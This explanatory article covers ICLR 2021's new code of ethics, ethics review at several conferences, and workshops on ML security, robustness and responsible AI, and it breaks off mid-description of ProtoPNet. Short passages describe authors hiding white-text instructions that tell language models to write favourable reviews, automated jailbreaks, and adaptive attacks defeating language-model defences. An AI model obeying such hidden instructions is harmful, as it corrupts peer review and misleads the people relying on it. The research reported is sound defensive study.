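# Safety workshops and the new code of ethics at ICLR 2021

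## The conference and its new code of ethics

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire their abilities from data. Its name comes from representation learning, which, as ICLR notes, generally goes by the name of deep learning: the system works out for itself which features of an image or a sentence matter, where older methods relied on engineers to specify them. The ninth edition took place entirely online from Monday 3 to Friday 7 May 2021. (A few planning documents still give 4 to 8 May.)

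Most ICLR papers are about models. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function does well on a collection of examples called the training data. To compare models, researchers score them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or data that everyone uses.

The organisers accepted 860 of 2,997 submissions, or 28.7 percent, according to Synced's *ICLR 2021 Announces List of Accepted Papers* (2021). Of the accepted papers, 693 appeared as posters and the rest as talks. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, lists 3,014 submissions. Authors submitted their papers through OpenReview, a website that also hosts the reviews. Under ICLR's *Call For Papers*, authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other, but anyone could read the reviews, and anyone with an account could comment during a public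 discussion phase.

A workshop is a one-day meeting within the conference, with its own organisers, speakers and call for papers. Finn and Koyejo, in *ICLR 2021 Guidance for Workshop Proposals*, asked for plenty of time for discussion, barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops, and ruled out work already published at machine-learning conferences, including the main ICLR programme. Workshop papers therefore tend to be early work. Four of the 28 workshops in 2021 covered security, robustness, responsible use and very large language models: Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, Robust and Reliable Machine Learning in the Real World, Responsible AI, and the Workshop on Enormous Language Models. All four ran at overlapping hours on Friday 7 May. Outside these four, Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues, in *Science and Engineering of Deep Learning*, wanted their workshop to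 help the field agree on shared values, including ethical standards.

ICLR adopted its own code of ethics, which authors and reviewers first had to follow in 2021.

### What the code says

ICLR's Code of Ethics dates from August 2020 and applies to everyone who contributes to the conference, from authors and reviewers to sponsors and attendees. It has eight principles:

- Contribute to society and to human well-being: everyone in the world has a stake in computing, and the needs of less advantaged groups get priority when interests conflict.
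- Uphold high standards of scientific excellence: report findings accurately and reproducibly, acknowledge all contributions, and assess whether work with human subjects needs approval from an ethics board.
- Avoid harm: consult experts and affected communities, and keep damage to people and the environment to a minimum.
- Be honest, trustworthy and transparent: disclose what a system can and cannot do, and any conflict of interest, including funding.
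- Be fair and take action not to discriminate: include underrepresented groups, and avoid building technology that shuts people out or helps to oppress them.
- Respect the work required to produce new ideas and artefacts: give credit, and respect copyrights and licences.
- Respect privacy: guard against re-identification and collection without consent, even where the law would allow them.
- Honour confidentiality: protect unpublished papers and other secrets, unless they are evidence of a breach of the law or of the code.

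Little of the code is specific to machine learning. The drafters acknowledged borrowing from the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity and from the codes of the UK Research Integrity Office, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. Seven of the eight headings follow the ACM's general principles almost word for word. The exception, on scientific excellence, reads more like part of a research-integrity code.

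The code defines harm broadly, as "negative consequences", and notes that well-intended actions can cause it. Those responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible, and those who intentionally build harm into a system must make sure that it is "ethically justified". The second requirement matters for security research, where researchers may publish a working attack so that others can fix the weakness. They have to supply the justification themselves, because the code offers no test for it. The code also has no scale for judging how serious a harm is.

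The code of ethics is unclear about how binding it is. Its opening paragraphs describe principles that "should not be seen as prescriptive", but near the end ICLR reserves the right to reject, "at any point", any work that violates the guidelines. The code could be read as guidance for most purposes, with rejection reserved for flagrant violations, but it does not specify which violations are flagrant. Some clauses use "must" (researchers must not fabricate data) and many use "should" (researchers should consider whether their results will meet social needs). Work can be rejected for violating either kind, so an author could not have worked out from the text alone which violations would lead to rejection.

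The code has no provision specifically on risks from more advanced AI, though its list of related documents includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 meeting and deal partly with AI far more capable than today's. The closest provisions are a request to analyse the "emergent properties of systems" with care, and duties to report signs of risk and to disclose a system's capabilities to whoever may deploy it. All three could apply to a credit-scoring tool as well as to a very capable model.

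### From submission to decision

Under ICLR's *Author Guide*, all authors had to read the code and explicitly acknowledge it when they submitted their papers, which were due by 2 October 2020. Those who saw an ethical question in their own work could add a section about it that did not count toward the eight-page limit.

Reviewers had to complete a short report on the code of ethics for every paper, ideally straight after writing the review. ICLR's reviewer guide describes a two-question form on which reviewers say whether there is a potential violation and, if so, give the reason.

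A yes answer went to the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers. Under ICLR's guide, area chairs were to gather information from the paper and from discussion with authors and reviewers, then make a recommendation and attach the evidence. The recommendation was not binding, and the area chair worked with the program chairs, who make the final decisions on papers, and the Ethics Review Committee (called the "ethics board" in some guides) to resolve the case.

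ICLR named six people to the committee: Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, Chihyung Jeon of the Korean university KAIST, Ayanna Howard of Georgia Tech, Miguel Luengo-Oroz of UN Global Pulse, and Margaret Mitchell of Google. Mitchell had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the risks of large language models with Timnit Gebru, an invited speaker at the conference.

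In a hypothetical case, a team submits a paper on a model that guesses people's political views from their photographs, which the team collected from a social network without asking anyone. The authors acknowledge the code and add half a page on possible misuse. Two of the three reviewers like the method and answer no to the first question on the form. The third answers yes and cites the privacy principle, since the people in the photographs never consented. The area chair writes to the authors, learns that no ethics board approved the data collection, and recommends acceptance provided that the team does not release the photographs. The program chairs disagree and pass the paper to the Ethics Review Committee. Its members advise that withholding the photographs does not make up for the lack of consent, and the program chairs reject the paper.

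They could as easily have accepted it, because the guides give neither a standard for deciding nor a list of possible outcomes. The written rules did not provide for the area chair's idea of conditional acceptance, which ICLR described as a new experiment when it tried it in 2023.

### How often papers ran into trouble

ICLR does not appear to have published how many papers were flagged in 2021, either on its blog or in connection with its 4 May town hall. So nobody outside the organising team can say how much work the committee had or whether it stopped any papers. Other conferences of the same period published more of this information.

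NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had gone further in 2020 by requiring a broader impact statement in every paper, whereas ICLR left the ethics section to authors' judgement. NeurIPS also recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who looked only at papers with both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, reproduces the organisers' summary of the results. Thirteen papers met both criteria. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, some of which had to drop problematic datasets. *AI Ethics Statements* recounts that NeurIPS replaced the impact statements with a checklist in 2021.

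The 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), which deals with language technology, gave a wider range of papers an ethics review. NAACL's ethics chairs set up a committee of 38 reviewers from 22 countries and sent it every paper with a credible flag, including papers that had no chance of acceptance, because they wanted all authors to get the advice. Of the 30 papers still in contention, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting 4. The program chairs made the final decisions and accepted fewer papers conditionally. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports about 150 flagged papers and 7 conditional acceptances.

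Bengio, Raji and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that NeurIPS adopted the same all-comers approach in 2021, with 105 ethics reviewers. ICLR published its own figures for 2023, when its five program chairs first went through all the flagged papers themselves. For instance, they kept papers on potentially biased models if the model had not been deployed and they saw no immediate harm, and sent other papers on such models to the ethics committee. Papers whose authors had no right to their data went to the senior chairs and the legal team. To save effort, the chairs gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10.

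| Conference | Flagged | Examined by ethics reviewers | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | no figure | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 7 | at least 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | at least 20 | 5 | none reported |

Rejection on ethical grounds was rare at all four conferences. NeurIPS 2021 received 9,122 submissions and rejected one paper in its main programme for this reason. If ICLR 2021 was similar, its code changed the wording of some papers but kept very few out.

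### From social impact to research misconduct

ICLR made its heaviest use of the code later, against plagiarism, dual submission (sending the same work to two venues at once) and collusion. The 2021 reviewer guide had listed plagiarism and dual submission separately from violations of the code, under "other violations", next to paper length and formatting. The 2023 chairs still treated all three as policy matters outside the ethics committee's remit. A year later ICLR called them direct violations of the Code of Ethics. Automated scripts had found a handful of cases among more than 7,000 submissions, and ICLR set up a committee to recommend penalties. None of the three terms appears in the code, though its clauses on credit, honesty and conflicts of interest can be read as covering them.

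For the 2026 conference, the program chairs extended the code again to cover large language models, which are trained to predict text and can now write a passable paper or review. The chairs derived two rules from existing clauses. The code requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions, so they must disclose any use of a language model. It also forbids false claims and fabricated results, so they are responsible for the model's errors. Reviewers who breach the confidentiality of an unpublished paper by entering it into a model also violate the code. The chairs also addressed a new practice in which authors hide instructions in a paper, in white text on a white background, telling a language model to write a favourable review. They treat this as attempted collusion, and if it works, they hold the reviewer responsible too.

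These rules were soon tested when an outside analysis classed 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use of language models, and that reviewers who wrote very poor reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

The organisers' later account describes only limited action against reviewers. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors over about 76,000 reviews and alerted area chairs when both classified a review as entirely machine-written, but the only penalty it mentions for bad reviewing is removal from the reviewer pool after repeated complaints. It was stricter with authors. Software checked the references in each submission, at least three people examined every paper with suspicious ones, and the chairs rejected all papers with references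 that turned out not to exist. ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural or content violations, but it gives no breakdown that would show how many involved ethical breaches.

During the same edition, the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs leaked from OpenReview, and reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. ICLR banned the offenders who belonged to its own community and rejected their papers.

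Authors submitting to ICLR 2027, whose decisions are due on 16 December 2026 according to its call for papers, must still acknowledge the same code. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now also requires a section on AI use in every paper. Authors must say whether a model helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, prove theorems or interpret results, but the policy only recommends disclosing help with drafting or literature searches. The line between required and recommended disclosure is not always clear, since "implement methods" is on the compulsory list and "create or edit software code" is on the voluntary one. The ethics statement, where authors can discuss a paper's consequences, remains optional in ICLR's author guidelines.

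The text of the code has not changed during this time. It is to be reviewed regularly, "initially on an annual basis", yet in January 2026 the page still gave August 2020 as the date of the last review. Either no later review took place or nobody recorded it. In practice, each year's program chairs have updated the rules by interpreting the code. This is quick, but authors have to piece together the current rules from blog posts. NeurIPS started later and also promised to update its code over time (NeurIPS, 2023). Contributors to the NeurIPS code included Dietterich, as well as Shakir Mohamed and Alice Oh, who were the general chair and one of the program chairs of ICLR 2021.

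### Objections and replies

Some doubts about such rules appeared on the ICLR 2021 programme itself. *Publication Norms in Responsible AI (#2)* (Srikumar and Campbell, 2021) announced an informal online social event, with two sessions for different time zones, about the practical difficulty of anticipating the consequences of one's research. It cited the requirements at NeurIPS but did not mention ICLR's own new code.

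One worry was that nobody would read what authors wrote about ethics. In a survey of NeurIPS 2020 authors, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) found that more than 75 percent of those who had submitted believed the broader impact statements played no part in the decision, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. ICLR's optional section avoids some of the boilerplate that a universal requirement encourages, but authors who haven't noticed an ethical problem can skip it, leaving reviewers to catch the problem.

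Reviewers are inconsistent in flagging ethical concerns. At NeurIPS 2021, Bengio and colleagues had two independent committees handle the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have given an overlap of fewer than one, but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it. On about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one of the two specialists saw an ethical issue. The organisers acknowledged the inconsistency and recommended better guidance and automatic searches for known problems, such as the use of datasets that their creators had withdrawn. ICLR's compulsory form may catch somewhat more problems than the optional box at NeurIPS because every reviewer has to answer, but it does not make their answers more consistent.

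*The Ethics Board* raises a different concern. It accepts that there could be legitimate reasons for the four NeurIPS rejections, such as biased data, but warns of "a fine line to rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome". The usual reply is that ethics review exists to improve papers. Bengio and colleagues called their review "educational, not prohibitive", and NAACL's ethics chairs thought a punitive process would be counterproductive. The low number of rejections supports this reply but does not fully answer the objection. Authors who must meet conditions before publication can hardly refuse them, and a code as broad as ICLR's gives them little to cite in their defence.

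The most basic criticism came from NAACL's program chairs, who had just run an ethics review. Their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* called such review highly valuable but concluded that a conference is the wrong body to carry it out, because the study is over and the data collected by the time a paper arrives. The chairs would leave studies with human subjects to institutional review boards, the university committees that approve research plans in advance, and questions about data rights to the legal departments of authors' institutions. NAACL's ethics chairs agreed that conference review comes too late for some problems, since adding a paragraph to a paper cannot repair data collected in breach of privacy. But they thought conferences should still review ethics, because publishing the questions early and asking them every year would lead researchers to consider them at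 the start of their next project.

The program chairs' remedy, review by institutional boards, is sound for questions of consent and data collection. It does less for a paper on generating convincing fake faces from public data, which may never come before a board. The chairs accepted that boards would first have to learn about AI's wider effects on society. Institutional review also leaves out researchers without an institution. For them, the chairs suggested a standing review board attached to the Association for Computational Linguistics, which would look at cases on request.

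## Two workshops on security, safety and robustness

Two of the four workshops, "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems" and "Robust and Reliable Machine Learning in the Real World", dealt with models that score well on a benchmark but fail on slightly different inputs. The inputs may differ because an attacker changed them or because circumstances changed.

### How inputs change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda led a model to label it a gibbon. Researchers describe the attacker's goal with a formula. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The worst-case loss is

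max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value. With colour values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. The main defence, adversarial training, adjusts a model's parameters to reduce this worst-case loss instead of the ordinary loss.

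Tiny changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a simple model takes the 3,072 colour values of a small image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by 0.01 or −0.01, and labels the image "cat" if the sum is above zero. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction reduces the sum can lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is enough to push a cat picture that scored 0.9 below zero.

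Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose a model recognises road signs correctly 95 percent of the time on dry days and 60 percent of the time in snow. If a tenth of the test pictures show snow, it scores 91.5 percent on the test. In a winter when seven in ten pictures show snow, its accuracy falls to 70.5 percent.

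### Joining security and safety

According to ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, the workshop was meant to bring together security and safety researchers. Security researchers study the worst that an attacker can do to a model, and build defences. Safety researchers, as the organisers used the term, study constraints that a system must satisfy, such as a rule that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians.

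The organisers were Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song. They invited nine speakers: Alina Oprea, David Wagner, Zico Kolter, Alan Yuille, Raquel Urtasun, Ben Zhao, Aleksander Madry, Christopher Ré and Aditi Raghunathan. Oprea, Wagner and Ré sat on the first panel with Goldstein and Adam Kortylewski. Ben Zhao, Madry and Raghunathan sat on the second with Catherine Olsson.

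The last of the seven topics in ICLR's call for papers was "Futuristic concerns about AI safety". This topic was close to the interests of the workshop's sponsor, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that recommended a grant of $3,000 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The money paid for a best-paper award of $1,000, an honourable mention of $500 and free conference registration for some authors (ICLR, 2021).

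Few papers address the futuristic topic. Judging by their titles, 39 of the 50 listed papers are about attacks and defences. Ten of these mention poisoning, backdoors or trojans, which are ways of corrupting a model through its training data or its parameters. Four papers are about safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and should avoid doing damage as it learns. The other seven cover subjects such as verification, explanations and anomaly detection. Some papers could go in more than one group, but any reasonable sorting would still put most of them under attacks and defences.

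The organisers described their workshop as making "the first attempts towards bridging the gap" between the two communities. ICLR had hosted a similar attempt two years earlier. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop of 2019 also brought in security researchers, but its organisers divided the field by type of problem:

- Specification: defining what a system is for, so that it does not exploit a badly chosen goal or cause needless side effects.
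- Robustness: designing the system to withstand disturbances, including attacks and new surroundings.
- Assurance: monitoring, understanding and controlling the system, including being able to interrupt it.

Attacks were the largest topic there too. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 14 on adversarial examples and 5 on long-term safety or value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. In 2021 only one title, "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents", clearly concerns long-term safety or value alignment. The 2019 panel had asked for work on attacks more realistic than small changes to images, and for complex environments in which to test value alignment. "Moral Scenarios" met the second request. The 2021 papers largely did not meet the first, and small changes to images were the main subject of the paper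 that won the honourable mention.

### Why earlier defences looked too good

That paper introduced RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers designed to resist attacks. It mainly measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes. Researchers can feasibly compute this exactly only for very small networks. For larger ones, they attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the model on more images.

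Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that many defences had only hindered the usual attacks. Those attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. If a defence flattens the gradient or adds randomness to it, the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. The developers of one defence presented at ICLR 2020 had reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy, but the figure fell to 18.5 percent under RobustBench's standard test and 7.4 percent under a slightly adapted attack.

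The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. The first two follow the gradient, with different loss functions and step sizes that adjust automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, not the gradient. Since it has less information than the others, it should rarely break many images that they didn't. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

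RobustBench excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation on every input, because no standard test handles them reliably. This could bias the ranking against good ideas of those kinds. Croce and colleagues promised to lift the restrictions once suitable tests existed. They also invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

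Most attention goes to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. In 2021 the best model reached 66.56 percent robust accuracy and 92.23 percent on unchanged images. By April 2026 the top score on RobustBench was 73.71 percent, from a 2024 model trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary model scores 94.78 percent on unchanged images and zero under attack. Some defences also score close to zero under attack, including one from ICLR 2020 that scores 0.26 percent. The standard test, AutoAttack, can also overestimate robustness. The model in second place reached 75.28 percent on it, but an attack designed for that model cut this to 73.10 percent.

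The top entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who call the problem "still unsolved" in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 of the defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or a similar design, and found the defended ones 7.6 points less accurate on average. More than half of the comparisons relied on a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap was 7.9 points.

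It is less clear how useful a high score is outside the benchmark. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for safety in use. They found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better under distribution shift, for instance on pictures from a different source. But many of the defended models were worse than ordinary ones at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes.

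### Attacks during training

The best paper, *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020), dealt with attackers who take part in the training. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model. Each device improves the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious device can send harmful changes, and the server cannot inspect the data behind them.

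Li and colleagues measured robustness as average accuracy on the honest devices after an attack, and fairness as how evenly accuracy is spread across those devices. The two goals can conflict. Methods improve fairness by giving more weight to devices on which the model does badly, but some of these may be corrupted. Discarding unusual changes makes a method more robust, but may also remove changes from honest users with unusual data.

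Ditto gives each device k a personal model v, which it chooses to minimise

F(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

F(v) is the loss on the device's own data, and w is the shared model. The second term penalises distance from the shared model, with strength λ. Every device learns alone when λ is zero, and they all use the shared model when λ is very large.

Suppose the model is a single number, the best fit to a phone's own data is 10, and the shared value is 8. If F(v) is ½(v − 10)² and λ is 1, the phone's value is 9. If attackers drag the shared value to −20, the phone's value falls to −5, but with λ at 0.1 it falls only to about 7.3. A small λ protects against attackers, while a larger one helps honest devices with too little data of their own. In a simple statistical model, Li and colleagues proved that the best λ falls as devices have more data, differ more from each other or face stronger attacks. The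 same λ also gave the fairest result.

In one experiment with pictures of clothing, half the devices had corrupted labels. On the honest devices, Ditto averaged 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 87.6 percent for models trained alone, 85.5 percent for the shared model and 63.7 percent for a method designed for fairness. Across all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust method. On clean data, it was 5 points more accurate than the fairness method and had about 10 percent less variance between devices.

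Ditto did slightly worse than the plain shared model on handwritten characters when half the devices sent random changes, reaching 70.0 percent against 70.3. The experiments also chose λ by assuming that each device could tell whether an attack was strong, which real devices may not be able to do. Li and colleagues left to future work the study of backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears.

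### Moral behaviour in text games

*Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was about harm that a program does without any attacker. It used 15 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. A player types commands such as "take eyepatch" and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often have no penalty for bad behaviour. For example, an agent that tries to steal a sailor's eyepatch gets a reward of zero, the same as for doing nothing much. Annotators read the games' source code and marked morally relevant events as good or bad, for the player or for others, on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1.

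The annotations served only to score the agents. To influence their behaviour, the researchers used a separate language model as a kind of conscience. A reinforcement-learning agent estimates a value Q for each possible action, roughly the reward it expects to follow. The researchers changed this to

Q′ = Q − γ × f

where f is 1 if the language model judges the action immoral and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much that counts.

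With γ at 20, the average harm to others per game fell 22 percent, from 0.892 to 0.698. But the agents' progress through the games also fell, from 2.34 to 1.93 percent of the maximum score. Harm per unit of progress hardly changed (0.381 before, 0.362 after), so much of the improvement may have come from the agents getting less done.

The conscience had been trained on ETHICS, a dataset presented in the main programme of ICLR 2021. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. They left out real dilemmas and kept cases on which most annotators agreed. The best model averaged 71.0 percent on the normal test and 47.9 percent on a harder one. Another model rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident. The annotators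 came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so the "shared" values in the title are those of a fairly narrow group, although Indian annotators agreed with 93.9 percent of the everyday judgements.

Later in 2021 the project grew into Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 games named after Pinocchio's conscience. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) reported a clearer result with an improved method. Harm fell by 39 percent, from 3.13 to 1.90 per game, although one passage in the paper gives the reduction as 64 percent. Progress stayed almost the same (3.68 and 3.64 percent). When the researchers replaced the language model with the annotations, harm fell to 0.13. The language model's judgement was therefore the weak point, and better models should help. But all these agents completed less than 4 percent of the games on average, so the experiments provide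 little evidence about capable agents. More recently, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) still found important limitations in standard methods for safe reinforcement learning.

### Reliability outside the laboratory

The second workshop, *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world*, focused on machine learning in actual use. Its three questions were whether principled research on robustness can get closer to real-world effects, how to show that deployed systems are reliable, and what social and legal problems they face. The two workshops overlapped in time and shared some speakers and organisers. Bo Li, an organiser of the first, spoke at the second, and Aditi Raghunathan, an organiser of the second, spoke at the first.

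Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research gave a talk called "AI in the Open World: Discovering Blind Spots of AI". A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model fails without warning, often because the training data contained few examples of it. An ordinary test set is likely to have the same gap, so a model can score well and still have blind spots.

Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer at Harvard, addressed the legal side in "Panda v. Gibbon: Legal Liability for Adversarial ML Attacks", whose title refers to the famous photograph of a panda misread as a gibbon. ICLR's call for papers had also asked for work on the legal consequences of a system being robust or not. These questions concern both the attacker and the company whose system was easy to fool.

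One contributed talk cast doubt on the test sets used as benchmarks. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. They had a model predict the label of each example without having trained on that example, and flagged the examples where the prediction clearly conflicted with the given label. They then showed each flagged example to five paid workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they showed only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. The workers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged examples they reviewed.

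The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent and ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 percent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was 0.54 percent for CIFAR-10, far too low to explain the low scores on RobustBench, and 5.83 percent for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet and found problems with 16 percent of the images that the method had not flagged, which suggests a true rate near 20 percent. In more than half of those cases, however, the image fit two labels, so the given label was more often incomplete than wrong.

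Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th place, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the annotators' typical mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3 to 9 percent, as it might in a company's own, messier data. However, the candidates for the corrected ImageNet labels came from a ResNet-50, and this may have favoured models that make similar predictions.

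### From images to language models

Since 2021, much of the research on robustness has moved from images to language models. The worst-case formula is harder to apply to text, which has no equivalent of changing every pixel slightly, and where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers also have different goals. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers it even though its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read, as some authors did in papers submitted to ICLR. Other attacks recover parts of the training data.

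In 2023 Zico Kolter, a speaker at the first workshop, and Andy Zou, a co-author of "Moral Scenarios", were among the researchers who published an automated method for finding jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreaks also worked on commercial models that the researchers had not used to find them.

The problem that led to RobustBench has also returned. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

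## The Responsible AI workshop

The Responsible AI workshop was about the people affected by models' decisions. Companies and governments use machine learning to help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, and whom the police focus on, often with models that are hard to interpret. According to ICLR's *Responsible AI (RAI)*, the workshop was to examine the limits of existing definitions of fairness, explainability, robustness and safety, and the trade-offs among them.

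Two standard definitions of fairness, equal error rates and equal approval rates, can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors in either group, but it approves 60 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. If the lender must instead approve 45 percent of each group, it has to turn away 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. A model can satisfy both definitions only if the two groups repay at the same rate or if its decisions are unrelated to repayment. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led Facebook's technical work on responsible AI, gave examples of such conflicts in a talk. He concluded that fairness is a process that never finishes and that AI specialists cannot settle it alone.

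The organisers were Ahmad Beirami, Emily Black, Krishna Gummadi, Hoda Heidari, Baharan Mirzasoleiman, Meisam Razaviyayn and Joshua Williams. Their eleven invited speakers included a roboticist, a professor of social work and a specialist in electricity grids. In *ICLR-21 Workshop on Responsible AI (RAI @ ICLR-21)*, Beirami and Gummadi (2021) especially welcomed contributed papers on the limitations of recent methods. Contributed papers could be at most four pages long. Four papers earned a spotlight talk.

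### Two spotlight papers

Wu and Yang (2021) spoke about detecting deepfakes, videos altered with deep learning. In *Practical Deepfake Detection* (2022) they deliberately degraded test videos. A leading detector handled the kinds of degradation it had been trained on, but not others that lowered the picture quality. One of their cases was a new year address by President Ali Bongo of Gabon, recorded after a long absence through illness. Opponents suspected a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later. The detector classified the original video as authentic with high confidence, but classified heavily degraded copies as fake. Such errors are most likely where people share videos over slow connections, so a detector could do the most harm in the countries its developers had least in mind. The weakness has persisted, and *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), a report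 on a competition between detectors, calls robustness "a long-overlooked problem" in the field.

Another spotlight paper tested a common way of explaining image classifiers. The input gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Many methods assume that the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter for the task. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli ranked the pixels of each image by gradient, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked, and trained a new model on each. If the assumption holds, the model trained on the top-ranked pixels should be clearly more accurate, but for ordinary models it often was not.

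A newly trained model might use pixels differently from the original one, so the researchers also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other. The gradients of ordinary models highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained models highlighted the digit. In this test, the more robust models were therefore also more explainable, but they were less accurate on unchanged images, as is usual with adversarial training.

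### The dispute over explanations

Gradients are one kind of post hoc explanation, computed after training to explain a model that is otherwise a black box. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a literature review, treats explainability as the foundation of fairness, robustness, privacy and safety, because people can check a model for these qualities only if they understand it. Three of the workshop's speakers were more sceptical of existing methods.

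Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard argued that popular post hoc methods are unreliable and can make a biased model look harmless.

Been Kim of Google Brain called on researchers to be critical of "ourselves, our methods and our goals", according to the abstract published by ICLR (2021). Kim had already helped devise a simple test for methods that use pictures to explain image models. In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Kim and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained models with random numbers, which destroyed everything the models had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same pictures. The pictures looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but they could not have shown what the models had learned.

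Cynthia Rudin of Duke University wanted to stop explaining black boxes and build networks that are interpretable from the start. Rudin's main example was ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, had published in 2019. It classifies a picture by comparing its parts with prototypes, typical parts that the network learns for each class:

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid, commonly 7 by 7. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing one part of the picture.
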